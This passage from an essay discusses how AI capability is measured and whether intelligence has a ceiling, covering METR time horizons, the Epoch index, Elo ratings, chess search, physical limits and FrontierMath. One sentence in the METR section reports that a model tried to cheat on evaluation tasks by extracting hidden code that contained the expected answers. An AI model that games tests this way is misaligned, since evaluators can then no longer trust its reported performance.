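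Sinha and colleagues then planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were no less affected. Models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem. One of them, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

Ord later changed his mind about the constant rate. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), Ord concluded in 2026 that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Zhao objects that the data can't show this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern even if each task's failure rate is constant. Suppose an agent's chance of success per step is 0.9 on half of the tasks and 0.99 on the other half. It completes 63 percent of ten-step tasks. A single constant failure rate across all tasks would imply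 39 percent for 20-step tasks, but the agent completes 47 percent, because most of its successes are on the easy tasks.

Real tasks vary in this way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Zhao addresses this by comparing repeated attempts at the same task. If the failure rate is constant within each task, two successes at a one-hour task are as likely as one success at a similar two-hour task. In METR's data, Zhao found no clear sign that failure rates fall within a task, and some evidence that they rise for five leading models. But this evidence depends on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, and the same pattern would appear if difficulty grew faster than the time a task takes a person.

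The formula for independent steps is therefore only a rough guide to how long a task an agent can complete. For example, if an agent with a success rate of 0.99 per step notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, the task length it has an even chance of completing rises from 69 steps to 693. Measuring this length directly avoids assumptions about how mistakes are related.

### METR's time horizon

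METR does this with more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled people to do most of them, records how long they take, and runs each AI agent on every task several times. It then fits a curve for the agent's chance of success against the logarithm of the human time. The human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent is the agent's *50% time horizon*. An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in much less time, because the horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not the agent's running time.

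The time-horizon scale has no maximum, and an agent can't score higher just by repeating short tasks. METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since many people could share the work. But a horizon is hard to measure without enough long tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. For many of the longest tasks, METR only had estimates of how long humans would take.

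The most recent figures are less certain still. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the model's horizon was about four hours at an 80 percent success rate. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored the model's attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer.

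In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse at work requiring judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

Whether progress looks sudden also depends on whether we count hours or doublings. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6 raised it by about seven. Lewis points out that if ability were proportional to hours, this one release would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress combined. But it added only about 1.3 doublings, while going from one minute to five hours takes more than eight.

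### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organization, combines the results of 41 tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the difference between the model's ability, C, and the test's difficulty, D:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(C − D)))

Here *a* describes how sharply the score rises with ability. If *a* is 1, each additional unit of ability raises the score from 50 percent to 73, then 88, then 95. Epoch AI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Because many models take several of the tests, it can place a hard new test on the same scale as an old one on which most models get full marks.

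Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra had the highest value in September 2026, at 166, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. On software tests alone, Lee puts Fable 5.1 ahead, 167 to 164, so the order of the models depends on which tests are included.

The index has no maximum, but its units come largely from the formula. Lewis notes that other curves fit the test results just as well and would give different distances between models. The zero and the unit are also arbitrary. GPT-5's score went from 2.7 to 150 when Epoch AI changed the scale. If a model got full marks on every test, the formula would give it no finite score, because raising C would always improve the fit. Epoch AI would need a harder test to measure the model's capability.

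### Elo ratings

Chess organizations use Elo ratings to predict results between players. A player gains points by winning and loses them by losing, and the change is larger when the result is a surprise. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score ten times as much as that opponent, counting a win as one point and a draw as half a point.

If a player takes a share *s* of the points against an opponent, the odds are *s*/(1 − *s*), which is Hutter's transformation, 1/(1 − *s*), minus 1. Shares of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 correspond to odds of 9, 99 and 999, and to rating leads of about 380, 800 and 1,200 points.

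Perfect play can still put a ceiling on ratings. Suppose perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and the best chess program draws 98 of 100 games against a perfect player and loses the other two. The perfect player takes 51 percent of the points, so its rating is only about 7 points higher than the program's. Two perfect players would always draw, so they would have the same rating.

Leading chess programs already draw so often from the normal starting position that tournament organizers start games from positions that favor one side. Lewis asks whether such games test another part of chess ability or whether the programs are no longer really playing chess. These positions can separate programs that would otherwise draw, but the size of the rating gap depends on which positions the organizers choose.

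### Units that mean something outside the test

A reasonable criterion is that rescaling a score is informative when the new units measure something that matters outside the test. Suppose a machine that sorts 99 percent of letters correctly improves to 99.9 percent. Less than 1 percent more letters reach the right address, so the percentage is a good scale, and its maximum limits what better sorting can achieve. Now suppose an agent's accuracy on each step of a 100-step project improves from 99 to 99.9 percent, and a single mistake ruins the project. The agent's chance of finishing rises from 37 to 90 percent, so the length of project it can finish is a better scale.

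A bounded score doesn't by itself mean bounded capability. It does for letters, because each mistake affects only one letter. But for projects that fail at the first mistake, the length of a feasible project may grow without limit as the score approaches 100 percent.

Elo ratings meet the criterion for chess, because being good at chess is nearly the same as being likely to win. They don't carry over easily to other abilities. Lewis argues that a model that beats another in 99.9% of programming contests isn't necessarily 1,000 times better at programming. The Epoch index doesn't meet the criterion by itself, but it may do so indirectly. Naam reports that among the models METR tested, each gain of about five points on the index corresponded to a doubling of the 80% time horizon.

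Time horizons seem to meet the criterion best, since employers often pay for work by the hour. But an hour of METR's tasks may not be equivalent to an hour of other work. Naam compared horizons estimated from the index with data on AI's performance in real work at OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, agents could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after Naam adjusted for unclear tasks and faulty tools, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons estimated from the index were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

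Part of this gap comes from how METR measures human time. The people it times are new to the task, and an expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast. Correcting for the full tenfold difference would reduce the gap at OpenAI from 33 times to about three. Naam attributes much of the gap to the messiness of real work, which automatically scored tests tend to leave out.

The same kind of data also shows rapid progress on longer tasks. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13 to 35 percent. METR's time horizons therefore seem to track a real increase in the length of tasks that agents can do, although they greatly overstate the length that agents can complete reliably inside these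 companies.

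## Do speed, memory and computing power count as intelligence?

An agent on a faster computer can often complete longer tasks without having learned anything new, and definitions of intelligence differ on whether this makes it more intelligent. Chollet treats speed, memory and recall as separate from intelligence, while the Legg-Hutter score counts them whenever they help the agent earn more reward, however many resources they require.

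### The best program for a given machine

The computer scientist Stuart Russell defines intelligence relative to the machine a program runs on. A perfectly rational agent would always take the action with the highest expected success, but no physical agent can do so, because choosing takes time. AI researchers have often written programs that would act perfectly if they ran infinitely fast, and then tried to speed them up. Russell doubts this approach, because the best program for a real machine may work quite differently. For example, a chess program that searched every line of play would run out of time before its first move on any real computer.

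An agent could stop thinking when more thought is no longer worth the delay. But deciding how long to think also takes time, and so does deciding how long to spend on that decision. Russell avoids this regress by comparing complete programs. A program has *bounded optimality* if no other program for the same machine does better on average in the environments it will face.

This definition implies a ceiling that some system can reach. A machine with *m* bits of memory can hold at most 2ᵐ different programs, so at least one of them must have the highest average. A better machine can have a higher ceiling.

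The best program for one machine may not be the best for a slightly different one, so Russell prefers a looser standard. A program passes if its worst-case performance on a machine faster by some constant factor at least matches that of any rival on the original machine. This standard is closer to Chollet's view, because a program ten times slower than its best rival can still pass.

### What search adds in chess

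Chess shows how much computing can add when there is almost nothing left to learn from data. Both players see the whole board, and the rules determine the result of perfect play from every position. A short program could find perfect play by searching every line, so anyone who knows the rules already has nearly all the information needed to play perfectly but lacks the time to work out the moves.

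Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, measured how much that time improves play. He trained a neural network for 2.5 days on games it played against itself, then tested it without further training. In each search, the program follows one line of play to a new position, which the network evaluates. The ratings come from 100-game matches against the chess program Stockfish and have a margin of error of about 50 points.

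| Searches per move | Elo rating | Gain per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 41 |

Searching turned a player of ordinary club strength into one rated far above any human, although the rating scale isn't exactly the one used for people. The gains shrink as the search gets deeper, but a player with a 41-point rating lead still scores 56 percent of the points in a match. The method may cause part of the decline, because the two deepest settings follow several lines at once, which can make each search less useful.

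Stockfish also gains less from extra speed when it has more time to play. According to *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games* (2023), making it 1 percent faster adds 2.1 points when each side has about ten seconds for the game, but 1.4 when each has about a minute.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared chess programs from 1957 to 2019. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 rating points, or about 73 per doubling. IBM's engineers had estimated 200 points for a tenfold increase when they planned Deep Blue. But newer programs also had better software, which may explain some of the gain associated with computing power. Thompson and colleagues cite a finding that a modern program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer, whereas Deep Blue examined 200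 million positions per second.

Braun's results also show that search can't easily replace good judgment. He trained a network one-thirteenth the size on the same kind of data. With 100,000 searches per move, it reached 2,873 points, about as many as the full network reached with 1,000. In an earlier comparison, another small network trailed its teacher by 176 points when both had 25 searches and by 258 when both had 250, so more computing increased the advantage of the network with better judgment.

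A post by Princeton CITP, a technology policy center, uses chess to argue that returns to computing power diminish sharply in general. Thompson and colleagues found a similar pattern in weather forecasting, where ten times as much computing power improved three-day forecasts by a third of a degree. Diminishing returns mean that each further gain takes more computing power, but they don't imply a ceiling. If every doubling of computing power added 41 points to a chess program's rating, the rating could rise forever, although each 41-point gain would take twice as much additional computing power as the last. Chess ratings do have a ceiling, but it exists because no program can do better than perfect play.

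### Speeding up the agent or its world

Hutter uses thought experiments to separate speed from intelligence. In one, a virtual world and everyone in it run twice as fast. Its inhabitants would notice only if they could see our world, which would seem to have slowed down. They would make the same decisions in half the time. So a process that made them infinitely fast would be an explosion of speed, but not necessarily of intelligence.

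If only the agent speeds up, its decisions can change. Suppose a doctor gets one test result an hour and must choose a treatment after each. If she thinks ten times as fast, she can consider each result more thoroughly, but she still gets only one new result per decision. If the laboratory works ten times as fast instead, she gets ten results per decision but has no more time to read them. Hutter expects both changes to improve decisions up to a point. Beyond that point, the doctor is limited by too little information in the first case and too little time in the second.

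Extra computing power could also support more inhabitants. Each would then have the same resources as before, so Hutter expects their individual intelligence to stay bounded. The society as a whole might still become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than a single ant, but he sees no clear evidence that larger groups make better decisions.

Speed alone doesn't seem to explain the differences between species. Hutter notes that people are more intelligent than dogs but not faster, and a dog that thought a thousand times as fast probably still couldn't learn algebra. If intelligence has an upper limit and people are close to it, machines could surpass people only in speed and information. People could then record a society of such machines and follow it in slow motion. Hutter thinks it unlikely that people are that close to the limit.

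### What a notebook can't do

Towell objects to Chollet's claim that tools can make up for a limited memory. A person can write 500 variables in a notebook and look up any of them, but can still relate only about seven at a time. Towell argues that the person could not find a pattern involving all 500 if no group of seven showed any trace of it. Just checking every group of seven would take 47 million years at one second each, since there are about 1.5 quadrillion groups.

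But a pattern that is invisible in every small group can still be easy to compute one step at a time. Suppose a machine has 500 switches, and its light is on whenever an even number of them are up. A person who sees only seven of the switches, or even 499, can't tell whether the light is on. But someone who checks all the switches one by one, remembering only whether the number up so far is even or odd, will always get the right answer.

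Discovering such a rule takes more work than applying it. The light could depend on any of 2⁵⁰⁰ subsets of the switches. A standard method from algebra can find the right one from a little over 500 random examples, in roughly 40 million small steps. A person with a notebook could carry out these steps in a little over a year, at one per second without sleep, and a computer could do it in less than a second.

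Some writers conclude from arguments like this that a superintelligence would be superior to a person only in its equipment. They say a machine that thinks faster, remembers more and shares knowledge among its copies does the same thing as a person, just as a crane does the same thing as someone lifting a box. This is plausible in principle, because a patient person with enough paper can carry out any computer program by hand, including one that predicts how proteins fold.

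In practice, differences in speed and memory can determine whether a task is possible at all. A modern AI chip performs about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second. A person doing one operation per second would need 32 million years to do as many. A notebook also can't supply the idea for a good method. Towell suggests that hunches are patterns the brain has detected but can't fit into conscious thought, and a mind with more working memory might be able to turn them into theories. This is speculative, but if it is right, memory affects which ideas a mind has as well as how fast it can use them.

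### Randomness for slow observers

Computing power can also reduce the amount of data an agent needs, so it isn't fully separate from learning efficiency. Suppose someone owns 1,000 locks with 1,024 possible codes each. The owner sets all the codes with a program that turns a secret 40-bit number, the *seed*, into a long string of digits that looks random. Two agents know the program but not the seed.

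The first agent thinks slowly and can't work out the seed, so it needs ten questions for every lock, or 10,000 in total. The second agent can test a billion seeds per second. It asks 50 questions to open the first five locks, then takes at most 18 minutes to check all 2⁴⁰ seeds against their codes. Almost certainly only one seed fits, and the agent can use it to open the other 995 locks without asking more questions. The Bayes-optimal learner, which has no limit on computation, would have the same advantage.

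*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines information relative to the observer's computing power. The definition uses whichever program can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit and gives the smallest average total length of program and encoded data, much like the total used in the Hutter Prize. The average length of the encoded data is the *time-bounded entropy*, the amount of information that looks random to this observer. The length of the program is the *epiplexity*, the amount of structure the observer can use.

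A good generator turns a seed of *k* bits into *n* digits, so the ordinary entropy of its output is only *k* bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that the time-bounded entropy is close to *n* for any observer whose computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. The epiplexity is close to a small constant, because the observer finds no structure to use. The proof assumes that such generators exist, which cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

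Another test of language models used rows of 64 cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, a simple rule updates each cell based on its own value and those of its two neighbors. The models were given the first row and had to predict the row 48 steps later. They soon predicted perfectly under one rule. They made no progress under another, called rule 30, although a computer that applies the rule 48 times gets the answer immediately. Under rule 54, they improved slowly and learned much of the structure.

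With rule 54, more computing eventually made much of that structure unnecessary. Some models predicted the last row directly, while others first worked out the rows in between. When computing was scarce, the direct models did better, probably by learning how recurring shapes move and collide. Above a certain amount of computing, the step-by-step models overtook them and the epiplexity fell abruptly, probably because these models had learned only to apply the rule repeatedly. Finzi and colleagues consider this case unusual and expect more computing to reveal more structure in natural data.

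Their definition also fits chess. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, started with little more than the rules, so measured by Kolmogorov complexity it learned almost nothing. But its network contains megabytes of structure that helps a player who can't search every line. Braun's network condenses an estimated 100 billion searches into 6.3 million adjustable numbers, so that later games need fewer searches.

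### The limits of physics

If computing power counts as intelligence, the laws of physics limit how intelligent a given amount of matter can be. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per arithmetic operation, some 240 million times Landauer's limit for erasing one bit. But a single operation involves many bits. If it erases 1,000 of them, the chip uses about 240,000 times the minimum energy, which leaves room for about 18 doublings of efficiency. At Braun's 41 points per doubling, these would add about 740 points to a chess rating, or probably fewer, because the gains from each doubling shrink. But Landauer's limit is lower for a colder computer, and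 a computer that never erases anything could in theory avoid it.

Quantum mechanics allows a system with energy *E* at most 4*E*/*h* elementary operations per second, where *h* is Planck's constant. In 2000, the physicist Seth Lloyd used this limit to calculate that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second if all its mass became energy for computing. The H100's 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second correspond to perhaps 10¹⁸ elementary ones, which is more than 100 doublings below Lloyd's limit. Nobody knows how to build anything close to Lloyd's computer, which would resemble a plasma at a billion degrees.

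Even Lloyd's computer could not predict some simple data, such as the output of a pseudorandom generator with an unknown 512-bit seed. A quantum computer can search *N* possibilities in about √*N* steps, so it would need about 2²⁵⁶ steps to find the seed. That would take Lloyd's computer about 7 × 10¹⁸ years, or 500 million times the age of the universe. Unless the generator has a weakness that allows a shortcut, its output would look random to any observer the size of that computer.

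A civilization could exceed the limit for one kilogram by using more matter. Hutter distinguishes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes an ever better computer, from an outward one, which turns more and more matter into computers. The inward explosion ends when the matter has become the best computer that physics allows, and the outward one ends when all the matter within reach has been used.

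No signal can travel faster than light, so signals take longer to cross a larger computer, as reggieraye points out in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*. Light takes about 42 milliseconds to travel the diameter of the Earth, long enough for a chip running at a billion steps per second to complete 42 million steps. The parts of a planet-sized computer would therefore do most of their thinking separately, like the members of a society. Adding matter could still help with problems that divide into independent parts, such as testing seeds, but much less with problems where each step depends on the one before.

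## Do the tasks run out?

Extra computing power helps an agent only if there is something left that it could do better. In a *closed* task world, such as tic-tac-toe or chess (Hutter's examples), an agent that already plays the best strategy cannot improve. An *open-ended* world keeps supplying harder tasks. Hutter thinks the real world is vastly richer than chess, possibly without limit.

Closed worlds vary greatly in size. Each of the nine squares in tic-tac-toe is empty or holds an X or an O, so there are at most 3⁹, or 19,683, arrangements, and a program can easily store the best move for each. A chess square is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, counting both colors, so there are at most 13⁶⁴, or about 2 × 10⁷¹, arrangements. Each of the 361 points on a Go board is empty, black or white, so there are at most about 10¹⁷². Most of these arrangements break the rules, so the true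 numbers are smaller. The observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, which fits Hutter's guess that it may hold enough matter for a perfect chess player but probably not for a perfect Go player.

Two tic-tac-toe players who never lose may still differ in how often they beat a beginner, because one sets better traps, but nobody can do better than win every game.

A closed world can nevertheless leave room for improvement for as long as physical agents exist. Hutter points out that it is easy to design a game too large for the accessible universe to solve, even if all its matter became one computer. Go on a board with a million points is probably such a game. It has a best strategy, but physical agents could always find ways to play it better.

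### Where new tasks come from

Mathematics does not run out of problems. Kurt Gödel's 1931 work implies that no computer program can list every true statement about whole numbers without also listing false ones. So any program that proves only true statements leaves some truths about whole numbers unproved, and a better program that proves those too still leaves others.

Solving one problem can also create more. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that limits how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), OpenAI said the result "re-opens questions" about how quickly computers could do such tasks. If the disproof is correct, researchers who had assumed that much faster algorithms were impossible now have a reason to look for them.

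Rivals make each other's tasks harder. A filter that stops nearly all of today's spam may miss most of next year's, because the senders study what gets through. The filter then has to improve just to keep its success rate. But rivals can keep pushing each other to improve only while there is still something to discover. Two tic-tac-toe players soon learn to draw every game, and then neither can learn anything more from the other.

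New tools create new tasks. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and mathematicians now have the job of translating proofs into it. An OpenAI model took 18 pages of ordinary mathematical prose to resolve a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the prose version could cite.

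On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked the proof. Understanding such a proof is a further task. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, didn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code is probably still a valid solution, but readers of the paper would be following a different proof.

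### Novel and learnable

A world needs more than a supply of new things to be open-ended in any interesting sense, since a random number generator supplies new things forever. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines open-endedness relative to an observer, who tries to predict a system's later *artifacts*, such as designs, theorems or game strategies, from its earlier ones. The system is open-ended for that observer if the artifacts are both novel and learnable.

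Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's expected loss in predicting artifact *T* after seeing the first *t* artifacts. The sequence is *novel* if, wherever the observer stops, every later artifact is eventually followed by one with a higher loss. It is *learnable* if seeing more artifacts always lowers the loss on any given later artifact.

An endless textbook would meet both conditions if each chapter used every earlier idea and added one more. Suppose the loss on chapter *T*, for a reader who has finished chapter *t*, is the number of ideas in it that are new to her, so ℓ(*t*, *T*) = *T* − *t*. After three chapters, she lacks two of the ideas in chapter 5 and seven of the ideas in chapter 10. If she reads chapter 4, both numbers fall by one.

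A television that shows random noise fails the test because, once an observer has learned that all pictures are equally likely, no later picture is harder to predict than the last. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated channels, the pictures may be novel every time, but they aren't learnable because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

The answer also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. An engineering student would find the designs new and could learn from them, but a mouse could never understand them, and a far more knowledgeable alien might find nothing new in them. So a more capable mind may run out of new things to learn in a world that seems inexhaustible to people.

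Limited memory can make the tasks seem to run out before they do. A person could read harder and harder Wikipedia articles and keep learning until her memory was full. She would then start to forget things that later articles assume, such as the definition of a derivative, and more reading would no longer make those articles easier to follow.

Real systems have been open-ended only for a time or within a narrow field. AdA, an agent that Google DeepMind trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks, kept acquiring new abilities, but after about a month the novelty began to level off. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited variety of the tasks and the size of the agent's neural network. They also count DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo as open-ended for human observers, because it kept finding strategies that beat even people who had studied its earlier ones. But Go is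 a single game with fixed rules, so the program would have no better strategies left to find if it ever reached perfect play.

Their definition doesn't require the loss to grow without limit. Suppose we measure the textbook reader's loss by her chance of failing a chapter's exercise, and each unfamiliar idea halves her chance of success. With *k* unfamiliar ideas, the loss is 1 − 1/2ᵏ, which keeps rising from chapter to chapter but never reaches 1. The textbook is open-ended on either scale, although only this one has a ceiling.

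### A ladder of opponents

The definition of an intelligence measure can include an endless supply of tasks. Hibbard proposed such a measure in *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011) because he had two objections to the Legg-Hutter score. That score gives less weight to environments with longer programs, although these are usually harder, and it counts rewards from the first step, before the agent has had time to learn.

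Hibbard's test is a game between two programs, a predictor and an evader. In each round, both choose 0 or 1 at the same time and then see each other's choice. The predictor wins the round if the choices match, and otherwise the evader wins. The predictor passes the test if, after some point, it wins every round, regardless of earlier losses.

The evaders form a ladder. In the version for machines with finite memory, rung *m* contains every evader with at most *m* internal states, and a predictor's score is the highest rung on which it beats all the evaders. On rung 1, an evader can react only to the predictor's previous digit, so there are four possible evaders: always 0, always 1, copy that digit, or reverse it. The predictor can keep a list of the four, predict what the first one on the list would do, and cross out any that don't match the actual evader's digit. Each mistake removes at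 least one of the three wrong candidates, so the predictor makes at most three mistakes.

The same method works on every rung, but the list of possible designs soon becomes enormous, reaching about 10²⁶ on rung 10. A predictor that follows the majority of the remaining designs would make at most 86 mistakes there, because each mistake eliminates at least half of them. It would learn very quickly from its opponent's moves, but it would have to keep track of about 10²⁶ designs.

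No predictor with finite memory can reach every rung of this ladder. As with any forecasting program, an evader can defeat it by containing a copy of it and doing the opposite of what it predicts. The evader needs at most twice as many states as the predictor, because it must also remember its own last digit, so a predictor with 1,000 states scores below 2,000. Hibbard proves that every finite predictor has a finite score and that, for each rung, some finite predictor reaches it. The measure therefore has no ceiling, though computing resources largely determine how high an agent can climb. Hibbard accepts this and sees some use in measuring what an agent can do regardless of the resources it needs.

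In another version, the rungs limit the evaders' computing time instead of their memory. This ladder is also endless, but a predictor can beat every rung. Alexander and Hibbard (2021), in *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, give such a predictor an infinite score. Its computing time must eventually exceed each rung's limit so that it can simulate every evader on the ladder. An evader that uses even more computing time could beat it but isn't on the ladder, so an endless series of tasks can still leave out harder ones.

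Alexander and Hibbard call the original choice of rungs "somewhat arbitrary", and describe ladders based on other ways of comparing how fast computing times grow. They also prove that no program can calculate the original score, or even always determine which of two predictors scores higher. Because the ladder consists of a single game, an AI could be very capable in other ways and still score badly.

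### How endless tasks can have a ceiling

Hibbard's score has no upper limit because it counts rungs. If rung *n* were instead given a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, as in the example of ever longer multiplication problems, the same agents on the same ladder could never score more than 1.

The weights can also fall without creating a ceiling, if they fall slowly enough.

| Weight of rung *n* | Score after 10 rungs | After 1,000 | After 1 million | Ceiling |
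|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | none |
| 1/*n* | 2.93 | 7.49 | 14.39 | none |
| 1/*n*² | 1.55 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| 1/2ⁿ | 0.999 | just under 1 | just under 1 | 1 |

If the *n*th rung has a weight of 1/*n*, the millionth rung counts only a millionth as much as the first, but the score can still exceed any number. The score does have a limit if the weights are 1/*n*², because they add up to only about 1.64.

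Weights like 1/*n* can't be probabilities, because probabilities have to add up to 1. So if success on each task counts for at most 1, a score for how well an agent would do on a randomly chosen task has a ceiling even if the tasks never end, while a score for how far up the ladder the agent can get may not.

### When a harder task isn't worth solving

Many practical tasks have a best answer. A van that visits ten addresses and returns to its depot can take 1,814,400 different routes, ignoring direction. A computer can find the shortest by checking them all, and no planner, however intelligent, can improve on it. If the driver's usual route is 2 percent longer than the shortest, better planning can save at most that 2 percent.

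This limits the value of better planning for one van, but a more capable planner could still help the company that owns it by moving the depot, combining orders or designing a better van. So even if many small problems have nearly perfect solutions, the solution to the larger problem may still be far from the best.

Even when harder tasks are available, an agent may have no reason to attempt them. Suppose solving level *n* of some series is worth 100/*n* dollars and costs 2ⁿ dollars. Level 4 is worth $25 and costs $16, but level 5 is worth $20 and costs $32, so the agent should stop at level 4. If better technology makes every level a thousand times cheaper, the levels up to 12 become worth solving, and another thousandfold reduction raises the limit to 22. In this example, more levels become worth solving as long as costs keep falling, but raising the limit much further takes a large fall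 in cost.

A task can also be hard without being worth anything. Finding a very distant digit of pi may take more computation than designing a drug, but hardly anyone would pay for it. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) notes that mathematical results differ in significance. Many of the hundreds of problems Erdős posed attracted little attention and turned out to be easy.

The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, had hoped that modern methods would settle the more obscure ones. He expected the remaining problems to be a core of interesting, difficult ones that would mark the limits of our knowledge, Quanta Magazine reports. If he is right, the supply of problems worth solving shrinks more slowly than the total number of unsolved problems.

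### FrontierMath

Tests of AI have repeatedly run out. Schaul and colleagues observed in 2011 that people had once treated arithmetic, memory, chess and theorem proving as indicators of intelligence, but stopped when machines outperformed humans at them. The same process has happened much faster with FrontierMath, Epoch AI's series of mathematics tests.

FrontierMath's hardest level, Tier 4, originally had 50 research-level problems. They can take experts weeks to solve, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In July 2025, the best model scored 6.3 percent and most leading models scored zero, according to Wolf's *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (2025). GPT-5 Pro later scored 13 percent, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38 percent. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent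 and then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

The early and late scores aren't strictly comparable. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) corrected 12 problems and removed seven. Even a solver that gets every problem right can't score 100 percent when some official answers are wrong, so errors in the benchmark caused part of the earlier gap below 100 percent.

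OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI used for scoring, including their solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* doesn't suggest that this access inflated the scores of OpenAI's models. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of the problems OpenAI had access to and 55 percent of the others.

A test like Tier 4 can only be so hard, because its writers must know the answers. Open problems don't have this limit, provided that someone can recognize a correct solution. In Epoch AI's newer test, FrontierMath Erdős, models therefore try to prove or disprove 68 open conjectures in Lean, so that a computer can check their proofs. Bloom selected the conjectures for interest and difficulty from 652 problems that were still open in August 2026 (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*).

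Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with at most $300 and 72 hours of working time. In the first results, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 and the other four models solved none. With more attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved five in total, at a cost of over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solution. It solved one of the five in all six of its attempts, at $47 to $271 each. It made two to five attempts at most of the other 63, and all of them failed. The same model could solve nearly all of one set of problems and few of another.

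Low scores on the Erdős problems may partly reflect the cost of writing proofs in Lean, which is required. A model may find a proof but run out of money before formalizing it, especially if the proof depends on earlier results that aren't yet in Lean's library.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, many of them in a single release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI. A quarter of the set was solved in about two months, so it may also run out soon, unless the remaining problems are much harder. Later scores will also be harder to compare, because new models' training data may include the published solutions. Epoch AI plans to correct for this by leaving out problems solved before a model's training data ends.

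A score on a list of 68 conjectures can't exceed 100 percent, and even 100 percent may be impossible, since some conjectures might be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms. Mathematicians can replace a list when models have solved most of it, as Epoch AI did after Tier 4, but they have to be able to judge which new problems are worth including. Hindustan Times reports complaints that AI companies have flooded mathematics with papers that human readers can barely understand. If people could no longer learn from such work, mathematics would stop being open-ended for them in Hughes and colleagues' sense, even if machines kept finding and solving harder problems.

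## How close people and current AI systems come to the optimal learner

If learning efficiency has a ceiling, its importance depends on how far below it people and machines are. Suppose the best possible learner could master some skill from 100 examples. If people need 120, a machine could learn from only slightly fewer examples than we do, and would need more data, greater speed or a better memory to surpass us by much. If people need 100,000, a machine could in principle learn from one day's experience what takes us nearly three years.

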